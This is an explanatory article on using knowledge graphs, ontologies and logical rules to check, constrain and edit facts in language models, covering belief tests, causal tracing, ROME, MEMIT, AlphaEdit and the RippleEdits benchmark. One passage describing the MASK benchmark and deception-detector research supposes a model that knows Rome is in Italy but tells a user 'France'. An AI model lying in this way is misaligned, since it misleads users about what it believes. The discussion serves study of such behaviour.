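# Using knowledge graphs, ontologies and logical rules to edit, constrain and check what language models believe

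## Facts as graphs, and facts inside a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. In learning to predict, it absorbs many facts about the world, which are stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. A knowledge graph instead stores each fact as a separate, readable entry, so anyone who finds an error can correct it. Researchers therefore use knowledge graphs, and the logical rules that go with them, to change particular facts in a model, constrain its answers and check its output. The recurring difficulty is that a model's output can differ from what it believes, so correcting the output may leave the belief unchanged.

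### A small graph about Rome

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, a fact in the form subject, relation, object. Three triples are enough for most of what follows:

- (Colosseum, located in, Rome)
- (Rome, located in, Italy)
- (Italy, official language, Italian)

A set of triples forms a graph in which each entity is a point and each relation is a labelled arrow. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) trace the phrase "knowledge graph" back to at least 1972 and its present popularity to Google's announcement of its own knowledge graph in 2012. Definitions still conflict. Hogan and colleagues define the term broadly, as any graph of data built to gather and convey knowledge of the real world.

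Wikidata, hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, is the most important graph here. Volunteers have edited it since October 2012 with the help of many bots, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million entities. Each item has its own identifier because names are ambiguous. For example, Elvis Presley the singer is Q303, and the album of the same name is Q610926. Wikidata also attaches constraints to some relations, such as that a territory normally has one capital. Entries that break a constraint produce a warning to editors but aren't blocked, so Wikidata contains exceptions and mistakes.

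Triples state particular facts. A general statement such as "all capitals are cities" needs something more, and that is the job of an ontology: a formal statement of the kinds of things in a domain and the rules that relate them. An ontology is a convention, and people can disagree about it. Hogan and colleagues give the example of an ontology in which every event has exactly one venue; under that convention the Olympics are not an event. For Rome, four rules will do:

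1. "Located in" is transitive. If x is located in y, and y in z, then x is located in z.
2. A place has the official language of the country it is in.
3. No place lies in two countries.
4. Nothing is both a person and a city.

A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from the triples and the rules. The simplest kind applies the rules repeatedly, adding each conclusion to the graph, until nothing new appears. Here rule 1 yields (Colosseum, located in, Italy), which nobody entered. Rule 2 yields (Rome, official language, Italian). It also yields (Colosseum, official language, Italian), which follows from the rule as written even though buildings don't have official languages.

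Reasoners also report contradictions. If someone adds that Rome is a person to a graph in which Rome is a city, the graph violates rule 4, and the reasoner can report that the entries cannot all be true. It cannot determine which one is false. A consistent graph can still contain false entries, for example if it placed Rome in Norway from the start.

Two conventions affect what a reasoner will conclude, and both matter when checking a model against a graph. The first concerns missing facts. The small graph has no triple about who built the Colosseum. Under a closed-world assumption, whatever is missing is false, so nobody built it, while under an open-world assumption the builder is unknown. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is the most widely used language for writing ontologies, and it uses the open-world assumption. The second convention concerns names. OWL does not assume that two names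 refer to two different things. If the graph places Rome in both Italy and France, an OWL reasoner with rule 3 will conclude that Italy and France are the same country. It will report a contradiction only if the ontology also states that the two are different. Hogan and colleagues explain that when all of OWL's features are allowed, no algorithm can decide in every case whether one statement follows from others. Practical reasoners mostly either miss some consequences or accept only a restricted language.

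### Facts without an address

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates the process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's list at the last layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. The surrounding program picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

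The numbers that a model computes for a particular input are its activations. The numbers that determine how it computes them, and that stay the same from one input to the next, are its weights. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, layer ℓ takes the activations $h_{\ell-1}$ from the layer before and computes

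$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(They leave out a rescaling step.) Each layer adds its contribution to a running total, and the functions Attn and MLP contain the weights.

In the first phase of training, the model predicts the next token in a passage from the tokens before it, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly so that the true next token would have scored higher. A second phase tunes the model towards answers that people rate well. Nobody enters facts as triples in either phase. The model learns that Rome is in Italy from a vast number of sentences, most of which mention it only in passing, and the same weights must also encode everything else it learns from the text.

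A fact in a language model has no label to search for, and it may well be stored in more than one place. Early work looked for single neurons that respond to single concepts, but later studies found that one neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have therefore shifted to features, which are patterns spread over many neurons and often take the form of a direction in the space of activations. This helps only up to a point. The MLPs seem to carry out much of the recall of facts, but an analysis that finds one pathway for a fact may miss others that do the same work, and finding a pathway does not guarantee control over it.

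A linear probe is a simple classifier for reading activations. It multiplies each activation at a layer by a learned number and uses the sum to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true. Alain and Bengio (2016), who named the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, stress that it measures only how well a flat boundary at that layer separates inputs with the property from those without it, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the difference.

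### Three senses of belief

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) were among the first to ask in an experimentally testable way whether a language model believes facts such as "Rome is in Italy". They use a deliberately undemanding notion of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was willing to attribute beliefs even to thermostats. On this view, a belief is a state that carries information and is separate from any motive, and we attribute beliefs to a system because doing so helps predict its behaviour. They choose "belief" over "knowledge" because knowledge traditionally requires truth and justification, and it is harder to argue that a model has those.

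The tests they attach to the notion of belief give it some content. A model that believes a claim should give the same answer when the question is reworded. It should also accept what the claim entails, and if the claim changes, the entailed claims should change with it while unrelated ones stay the same. In their example, a model that comes to accept that a viper is a vertebrate should also accept that a viper has a brain, but its answer on whether vipers are venomous should not change. Both people and models have these properties to varying degrees.

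A researcher studying a model's "beliefs" might measure at least three things. The easiest to measure is what the model says. One answer is weak evidence of belief, so Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, look for an answer that stays the same across several related questions. This lets them distinguish lying from error. If a model consistently places Rome in France, it is mistaken. If it consistently places Rome in Italy but tells a particular user "France", it may be lying.

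A second approach looks at what a model acts on. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a system to have a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this idea into a statistical model. They suppose that for each case, say a patient who may have kidney disease, a single hidden number z between 0 and 1 stands for the model's degree of belief. Some prompts ask for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to order a test. For a yes-or-no decision a, the simplest version of their model is

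$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{logit}(z),$$

where logit is the logarithm of the odds and α and β are constants for that kind of decision. If a z inferred from the stated probabilities also predicts the decisions, then "belief" is a useful description. If no single number can do both jobs, it isn't.

It is hard to infer a chatbot's beliefs from its behaviour because it has so little behaviour to observe. Smith and colleagues point out that an observer has a fair idea of what a dog wants, and can work back from its actions to its beliefs. A language model's wants are as uncertain as its beliefs, and in plain conversation its only actions are more utterances. A model that writes and runs code, or makes bookings, gives an observer more evidence of its beliefs.

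Herrmann and Levinstein look instead at a third thing, what a model's activations represent. They want to find an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false, and they set four conditions for calling it belief-like. The tag should be accurate on matters where the model ought to be right. It should be coherent, so that "Rome is in Italy" and "Rome is not in Italy" get opposite tags. It should work the same way across subjects, from geography to arithmetic. And the model should use it in producing its output. The last condition matters a lot because a probe can succeed by detecting something other than truth. In a test set of well-settled facts, the true sentences are also the ones that are widely accepted and easy to verify online. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that representing something is not enough for believing it, since truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs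 and other representations have other standards.

A more basic objection is that a model only predicts the next token. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) describes the model in the strict sense as a function from a sequence of tokens to a set of probabilities, which does nothing until it forms part of a larger system such as a chatbot. The note ties belief to behaviour, so the bare function seems a poor candidate for having beliefs. A stronger version of the objection holds that sequence prediction rules out knowledge altogether. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and tracking the truth turned out to help. Likewise, representing where Rome is could help a model predict text about Rome. Their reply seems right, but it shows only that such representations are possible.

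A model could believe a claim in one of the three senses but not in another. After some intervention, for example, it might complete "Rome is a city in" with "France" but plan a train journey from Milan to Rome without a border crossing. A prompt that tells the model to assume Rome is French might also change its answers, either by altering its belief for the length of the conversation or by merely starting role-play. Smith and colleagues argue that these two effects are hard to tell apart. A model could also act consistently on a claim while a probe finds no trace of it, just as a chess program that searches through possible moves may regularly play a certain kind of attack although nothing inside it represents that kind of attack.

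For editing and checking, a model can be said to believe a claim if it consistently answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true. This working definition relies on the first two senses. Herrmann and Levinstein would object that behaviour alone is not enough evidence of stable beliefs in a language model, whereas Smith and colleagues hold that belief does not require an internal representation.

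### Checking, constraining and editing

A model's developers can use the Rome graph in three ways. The least ambitious is to check the model's answers. A program turns each answer into a triple and compares it with the graph. "The Colosseum is in Italy" passes because it follows by rule 1. "The Colosseum is in France" fails because, with rule 3, it contradicts the graph, provided the ontology lists the two countries as different. "The Colosseum has eighty entrances" neither follows from the graph nor contradicts it, so under the open-world reading the program should return "unknown" and not "false". The conversion to a triple can go wrong. For example, there is a Rome in the American state of Georgia, and a checker that matches the name to the wrong city will reject a true sentence.

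Constraining a model means applying a rule before it answers. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, so the program that runs it can set to zero the probability of any token that would lead to a forbidden answer. "France" then never appears after "The Colosseum is in". Developers can also build the rule into training by adding a penalty whenever the model gives high probability to a set of claims that breaks it. The first method makes the model's beliefs harder to check, because if the program allows only "Italy", that answer is no evidence of what the model would otherwise have said.

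The most ambitious use is editing, such as changing the triple (Rome, located in, Italy) to (Rome, located in, France), first in the graph and then in the model. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran et al., 2024) uses this example and notes that the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome would also have to change. It calls these consequences ripple effects.

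In the graph, the rules determine exactly what changes. The Colosseum moves to France by rule 1. Rome loses Italian as its official language by rule 2, but it does not gain French until someone adds a triple for France's official language. Italy's official language and the Colosseum's location in Rome stay the same. The language people speak in Rome is a separate relation that no rule here covers, and most Romans would presumably keep speaking Italian for a good while after a change of border.

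Other consequences have no single right answer. Suppose the graph also lists Rome as the capital of Italy and has a rule that a capital lies in its own country. The edit then produces a contradiction, which we could resolve by giving Italy another capital, dropping the rule, or making an exception for Rome. Logic alone does not determine the right option, so philosophers have developed theories of belief revision.

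Even in a graph, an edit can leave outdated conclusions behind. If the reasoner had already stored (Colosseum, located in, Italy) as a conclusion, that triple remains after the edit unless something removes it and runs the rules again. A language model may have the same problem with nearly everything it holds. Its training text directly stated many times that the Colosseum is in Italy, so the model did not need to derive this from the location of Rome, and no reasoner checks the weights after an edit to remove what no longer follows.

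## Rewriting one fact in the weights: ROME

An editor corrects a fact in a knowledge graph by finding the triple and replacing its object. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to do much the same to a language model in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the part of the network that recalls a fact, then made one small change to one weight matrix there. Their method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Most later editing methods follow the same approach, known as locate-then-edit, although researchers soon disputed whether locating a fact helps to edit it.

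### Tracing a fact through the network

The locating step, causal tracing, corrupts the model's information about the subject of a sentence and then searches for internal states that repair the damage. Meng and colleagues run GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

The clean run processes the prompt unchanged and saves every activation. The corrupted run adds random noise to the numbers that represent the tokens of "Space Needle" before the first layer. This obscures the subject, so the model will probably give a wrong answer. The restored run starts with the same noise but replaces the activation at one chosen token and layer with the one saved from the clean run, then lets the model compute the rest. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried much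 of the information the model needed.

Write $\mathbb{P}[o]$ for the probability of the correct object $o$ in the clean run, $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the state at token $i$ and layer $\ell$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of that state are

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\mathrm{clean}\;h_i^{(\ell)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o].$$

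For a similar Space Needle prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" without noise and 0.001 with it, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.4, that state's indirect effect would be 0.399.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered an average of 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, because the model produces its answer there, but the effect at the earlier site was a new finding. Restoring only the MLP contributions at this earlier site had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

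They also repeated the test with the MLPs at that token frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, which suggests that those states act through the MLPs above them. Freezing attention had no comparable effect.

From these results they proposed that the model assembles a representation of the subject by the last token of the subject's name, that MLPs in the middle layers respond by adding properties of the subject to the running total, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well, which matters for the later dispute. Causal tracing is fairly imprecise. Hase and colleagues point out that in practice it restores several neighbouring layers at once, often five or ten, so it identifies a region rather than a single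 layer.

### A matrix as a memory

The first matrix in an MLP, followed by a simple non-linear function, turns the incoming activations into a long list of numbers $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns $k$ into the output $v = Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $k$ as a key that identifies the subject and $v$ as a value that holds what the model recalls about it. On this view, $W$ is a lookup table whose entries are all stored in the same weights. If the columns of $K$ are the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ are their values, then $WK \approx V$ after training.

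To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that leads the model to say "Paris". To get the key, ROME runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", records the key at the last token of the name in each text, and averages the results.

ROME finds the value by gradient descent. It keeps the weights fixed, replaces the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ until the model gives a high probability to "Paris". A second term in the objective penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Without it, the search might find a vector that produces "Paris" by making the model represent the Space Needle as something other than a tower.

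What remains is to change $W$ so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$ and the old keys keep their values as nearly as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*.$$

The solution fits on one line. Let $C = KK^{\top}$, which measures how often keys point in each direction. Since $W$ was already the best fit to the old pairs, the minimisation forces the change to satisfy $(\hat{W}-W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$ for some vector $\Lambda$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ and then imposing the constraint gives

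$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The change is rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. Nobody has the full set of keys from training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

A case with two-number keys shows what the formula does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, $k_* = (1,0)$ and $v_* = (0,2)$. Before the edit the key retrieves $(1,0)$. The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is $(-1,2)$ and the denominator is 1, so $\Lambda = (-1,2)$ and

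$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now $\hat{W}k_* = (0,2)$, as intended. A key at right angles to $k_*$, such as $(0,1)$, still retrieves $(0,1)$. But suppose another Seattle landmark has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which partly overlaps with the Space Needle's. It used to retrieve $(0.6, 0.8)$ and now retrieves $(0,2)$, the new value for the Space Needle, so the model may well place this landmark in Paris too.

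The matrix $C$ limits such damage to common keys at the expense of uncommon ones. Suppose the sample of text contains the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ once each and the key $(0.6,0.8)$ nine times. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.676, -0.432)$, and after the edit the landmark's key retrieves about $(0.51, 0.98)$, much closer to what it retrieved before the edit. But the rarer key $(0,1)$, which ROME previously left alone, now retrieves about $(0.64, -0.28)$.

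### Scoring an edit

An edit should change the model's answer to a question, even when the question is reworded, without changing its answers about other facts. Meng and colleagues first measured this on zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), an existing question-answering dataset. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is the model's top answer. The paraphrase score is the same share when the question is reworded. Specificity is the model's accuracy on an unrelated fact.

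On zsRE, ROME did not clearly outperform other methods. Its efficacy on GPT-2 XL was 99.8%, compared with 99.6% for plain fine-tuning of one layer and 99.4% for MEND, which trains a second network to convert the gradient for a new fact into a change of weights. MEND, which had been trained on zsRE data, beat ROME on paraphrases. Specificity was between 23% and 25% for every method, about the same as for the unedited model. Meng and colleagues concluded that zsRE's specificity score detects little of the damage from edits, because the unrelated facts it tests come from a huge pool, while edits mostly spoil facts about similar subjects.

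CounterFact is a set of 21,919 false statements that the model initially considers unlikely, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris rather than Seattle. Each comes with two rewordings and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old object is correct and the edit should not change the answer. The scoring is more lenient than requiring the new object to be the model's top answer. An edit counts as effective if the model now gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. For neighbouring subjects, the old object must remain more probable. A model that ranked the two objects at random would score 50% on every measure.

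These are the results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, in per cent:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Plain fine-tuning ranked first on efficacy, succeeding on every target, but it spoiled the answers to nearly 90% of the neighbouring prompts. Capping the weight changes preserved those answers, but the edits then failed on more than half of the rewordings. Only ROME did well on both neighbouring prompts and rewordings.

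Meng and colleagues used both MEND and ROME to edit GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. In generated text, the MEND-edited model also placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine. ROME left Millikan's field unchanged, but the model it edited credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues list this tendency to guess plausible but baseless facts as a limitation. Fifteen volunteers who compared texts after 50 edits tended to find ROME's more consistent with the new fact than those from capped fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

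An edit also works in only one direction. A model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris may still name it as the iconic landmark of Seattle, and correcting that requires a second edit. These scores don't test whether other facts that follow from the edited one change with it.

These scores all date from 2022 and come from small models tested with one edit at a time. Later audits found that such scores overstate what an edited model has learned.

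### Thousands of edits: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Bringing a model up to date means changing more than one fact, but ROME becomes less effective when applied repeatedly. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found that it did well on GPT-J for up to ten edits but was already getting worse at 32. Their method, MEMIT, calculates the change for a whole batch of facts at once and spreads it over several layers.

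The batch calculation relaxes ROME's demand that the new key retrieve exactly the new value. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as the main difference between the two objectives: MEMIT counts a miss on a new fact as an error to be minimised along with the errors on old facts. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and their target values as the columns of $V_1$, the change is

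$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1,$$

where $C_0$ plays the role of ROME's $C$, multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old facts count. In the two-number example with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT goes only halfway. The edited key retrieves $(0.5, 1)$ instead of $(0,2)$, and the neighbouring key $(0.6,0.8)$ retrieves $(0.3, 1.4)$, so the disturbance is half as large too.

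Spreading the change over layers makes up for some of this. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits the MLPs of layers 3 to 8. It first finds the state that layer 8 should have at the subject's last token, using the same sort of search that ROME uses for $v_*$. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the required change, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies whatever remains. After editing each layer, it runs the model again, because a change in one layer alters the keys in all the layers above.

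After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on neighbouring subjects. ROME scored about 50% on all three, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning scored 99.4% on efficacy, but the model could no longer write usable text.

MEMIT still trades old facts against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to end the trade by allowing only changes that the old facts cannot feel. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of facts to preserve. If a change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, then $(W+\Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, and every one of those keys retrieves what it did before, however large the change is. Changes of this kind make up what Fang and colleagues call the null space of $K_0$. AlphaEdit computes a matrix $P$ that projects any change into this space, and then looks for the best edit of the form $\Delta P$. A further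 term protects the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}.$$

In the two-number example, suppose that $(0.6,0.8)$ is the key to preserve. Only the direction at right angles to it, $(0.8,-0.6)$, is then free. If we leave out the identity matrix $I$, which keeps the changes small, the edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\2&-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

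The edited key retrieves $(0,2)$ and the neighbouring key retrieves $(0.6,0.8)$, both as intended. The unprotected key $(0,1)$ now retrieves $(0.75,-0.5)$. If we tried to preserve $(0,1)$ as well, no free direction would remain and we could not make the edit.

Real models come close to this last situation. Fang and colleagues build $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than the 16,384 dimensions of a key in GPT-J. They note that hardly any direction is completely unused in practice. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the sample uses it very little, which it defines as an eigenvalue below 0.01. As a result, the proof that preserved facts stay unchanged holds only approximately for real models, and only for the sampled facts.

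Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy and 94.2% on paraphrases, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. On GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was almost as high as AlphaEdit's, and AlphaEdit mainly did better at leaving neighbouring subjects unchanged (75.5% against 63.6%). Llama 3's score for neighbouring subjects still fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit, presumably because many of the neighbours were not in the protected sample.

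Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced the efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores at 2,000 edits, but the scores fell sharply by 5,000. Among the other model families they tried, AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 but reached only 45% efficacy on Gemma 2. They suspect the cause is an extra rescaling step after each MLP in Gemma 2, since the method assumes that a change in the MLP's output is added directly to the running total. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but the unedited model's scores were already close to chance, so that result is weak evidence about the method.

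Locate-then-edit is still a mainstream approach in late 2026, and its main difficulty is still that all edits share the same weights. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *Capacity Allocation at the Source* that the overlap between two rank-one changes is the product of two terms, the similarity of the edits' keys, adjusted for the keys already in use, and the similarity of the required changes in value. They reduce the second term by making each change in value use as few dimensions as possible. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits in sequence under several settings, and each earlier method they tested collapsed or got much worse in at least one. Their method, which protects the most heavily used directions most strongly, held up in all of them. They tested only GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, so these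 results are little evidence about editing the much larger models now in use.

### Does finding a fact help to change it?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their account of where a model stores facts. They tried the edit at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL, and it generalised best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, about where causal tracing had identified. But this compares averages over many facts. If tracing can locate a particular fact, it should also predict where to edit it.

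Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. For many of these, the tracing effects were strongest outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. The researchers applied ROME to each fact at nine layers and measured how much the edit raised the probability of the new object, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing effect and edit success were unrelated.

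The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation may simply reflect the failure of edits to the last layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and tasks other than inserting a falsehood, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It made one of its larger contributions on a task they had designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit makes the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject.

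This refutes the inference that if tracing finds a fact at layer 16, then layer 16 is the best one to edit. It doesn't show that ROME fails or that tracing measures nothing. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the subject's last token, and that ROME works better there than at other tokens. Their explanation is that a change in one layer can override what other layers contribute to the running total. Many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so. This is close to the original conjecture that one middle layer is as good as another. If the conjecture is true, we should not expect an edit to work best at the layer where the fact is already stored.

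By the same reasoning, a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores something. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined earlier work that seemed to trace truthfulness to 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up each layer's attention) in a model with 7 billion weights. They searched for the best possible edit at those heads, and it worked about as well as retraining the whole model to be truthful. Doing the same at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads they tried, five were enough on their own. Truthfulness is a broad habit and not a single fact, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ROME. It does suggest that a strong enough edit can succeed in many places, so success in one place is little evidence of what was there before.

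Later work has also raised doubts about how stable the traces are. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. These are only a few examples, but such variation would be a problem for ROME, which has to pick one layer to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in two models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Averaged over facts, the strength of a layer's trace correlated closely with how well editing that layer worked in one model (0.98), but only weakly in the other (0.33).

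Where a model recalls facts also seems to vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found the familiar reliance on early MLPs in GPT and Llama models, but in models based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers mattered more. Even so, when Suresh and Hariharan used AlphaEdit, which rewrites MLPs, on a somewhat larger Qwen model, efficacy was 99.8%, and the edits affected neighbouring subjects less than in any other model where they took hold. This suggests that an edit doesn't have to be made where the model recalls the fact.

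Some researchers reply that location does matter, but that causal tracing is the wrong way to find it. According to *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), tracing concentrates too much on the subject, which leads ROME and MEMIT to change other facts about the same subject. This fits ROME's design, in which the key depends on the subject alone, so a question about the Space Needle's height retrieves the same new value as a question about its city. The paper proposes selecting individual neurons for the fact as a whole.

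In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirm that choosing components by causal tracing often works no better than updating the whole model. They argue that methods that look only at the final answer tend to pick out the components that extract a fact and put it into words. Editing those components could leave the fact itself in place, and a different question might still bring it out. They instead searched for the layers that look up the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained linear probes on each layer's activations and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs to give some athletes a different sport.

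When the edits targeted individual athletes, models edited at the lookup layers were the least likely to choose the old sport in a multiple-choice question. To test whether the old facts would return, each edited model was also retrained on the true sports of half the athletes and then asked about the other half. Models edited at the lookup layers recovered less of the old information, or recovered it more slowly. Probes of the activations gave further evidence that the edit had changed the stored information and not just the answer. The experiments covered small sets of facts and used gradient descent, so they don't show that ROME's one-step change would benefit from the same choice of layers.

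## Testing whether the consequences of an edit follow: RippleEdits

CounterFact can test whether an edited model places the Space Needle in Paris however the question is worded, but not whether the model then names the euro as the currency a visitor would need. Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark to test such consequences.

RippleEdits represents what a model knows as a graph $K$ of triples. An edit $\delta$ changes $(e, r, o)$ to $(e, r, o^*)$. Its ripple effect $R(\delta)$ is the set of triples that the model has to add, change or delete so that $K$ describes the world after the edit. The size of this set, $|R(\delta)|$, is the edit's severity. For example, moving Rome to France is a severe edit, while giving the singer Prince another sibling is a mild one. Nobody can list all of $R(\delta)$ for a real model, so the benchmark tests only facts within two steps, or hops,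 of the edit's subject or object.

### Six tests for Prince's new brother

In the paper's main example, the edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince. Six criteria then apply:

| Criterion | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation is symmetric |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
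| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, because the paper treats this name as an alias of Prince |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

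The two kinds of compositionality differ in where the edited fact sits in the chain. In the first, the chain starts from Prince, follows the edited fact to Carminowe and continues to a fact about Carminowe. In the second, it starts from another entity, leads to Prince and ends with the edited fact.

The rules alone don't determine who Prince's mother should be after this edit, just as they don't determine what should follow from moving Italy's capital to France. Elsewhere the paper gives a rule that if x is a sibling of y, and z is y's mother, then z is also x's mother. Applied here, the rule would replace Prince's mother with Carminowe's. The edit could instead replace Carminowe's mother with Prince's, or make the two men half-brothers.

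### From Wikidata to test questions

Cohen and colleagues generated the tests from Wikidata, using 54 relations. For each relation $r$, they wrote by hand a set $D_r$ of other relations that depend on it, with a rule for working out each new value. If someone's mother changes, for example, that person's siblings, aunts and uncles may change too. They used these rules to generate the questions on logical generalisation, and relations outside $D_r$ to generate those on relation specificity. For compositionality, a program looks up Wikidata triples that begin with the new object or end with the edited subject, and joins them to the edit. A hand-written template for each relation, such as "The date of birth of ⟨e⟩ is", turns the result into text for the model to complete.

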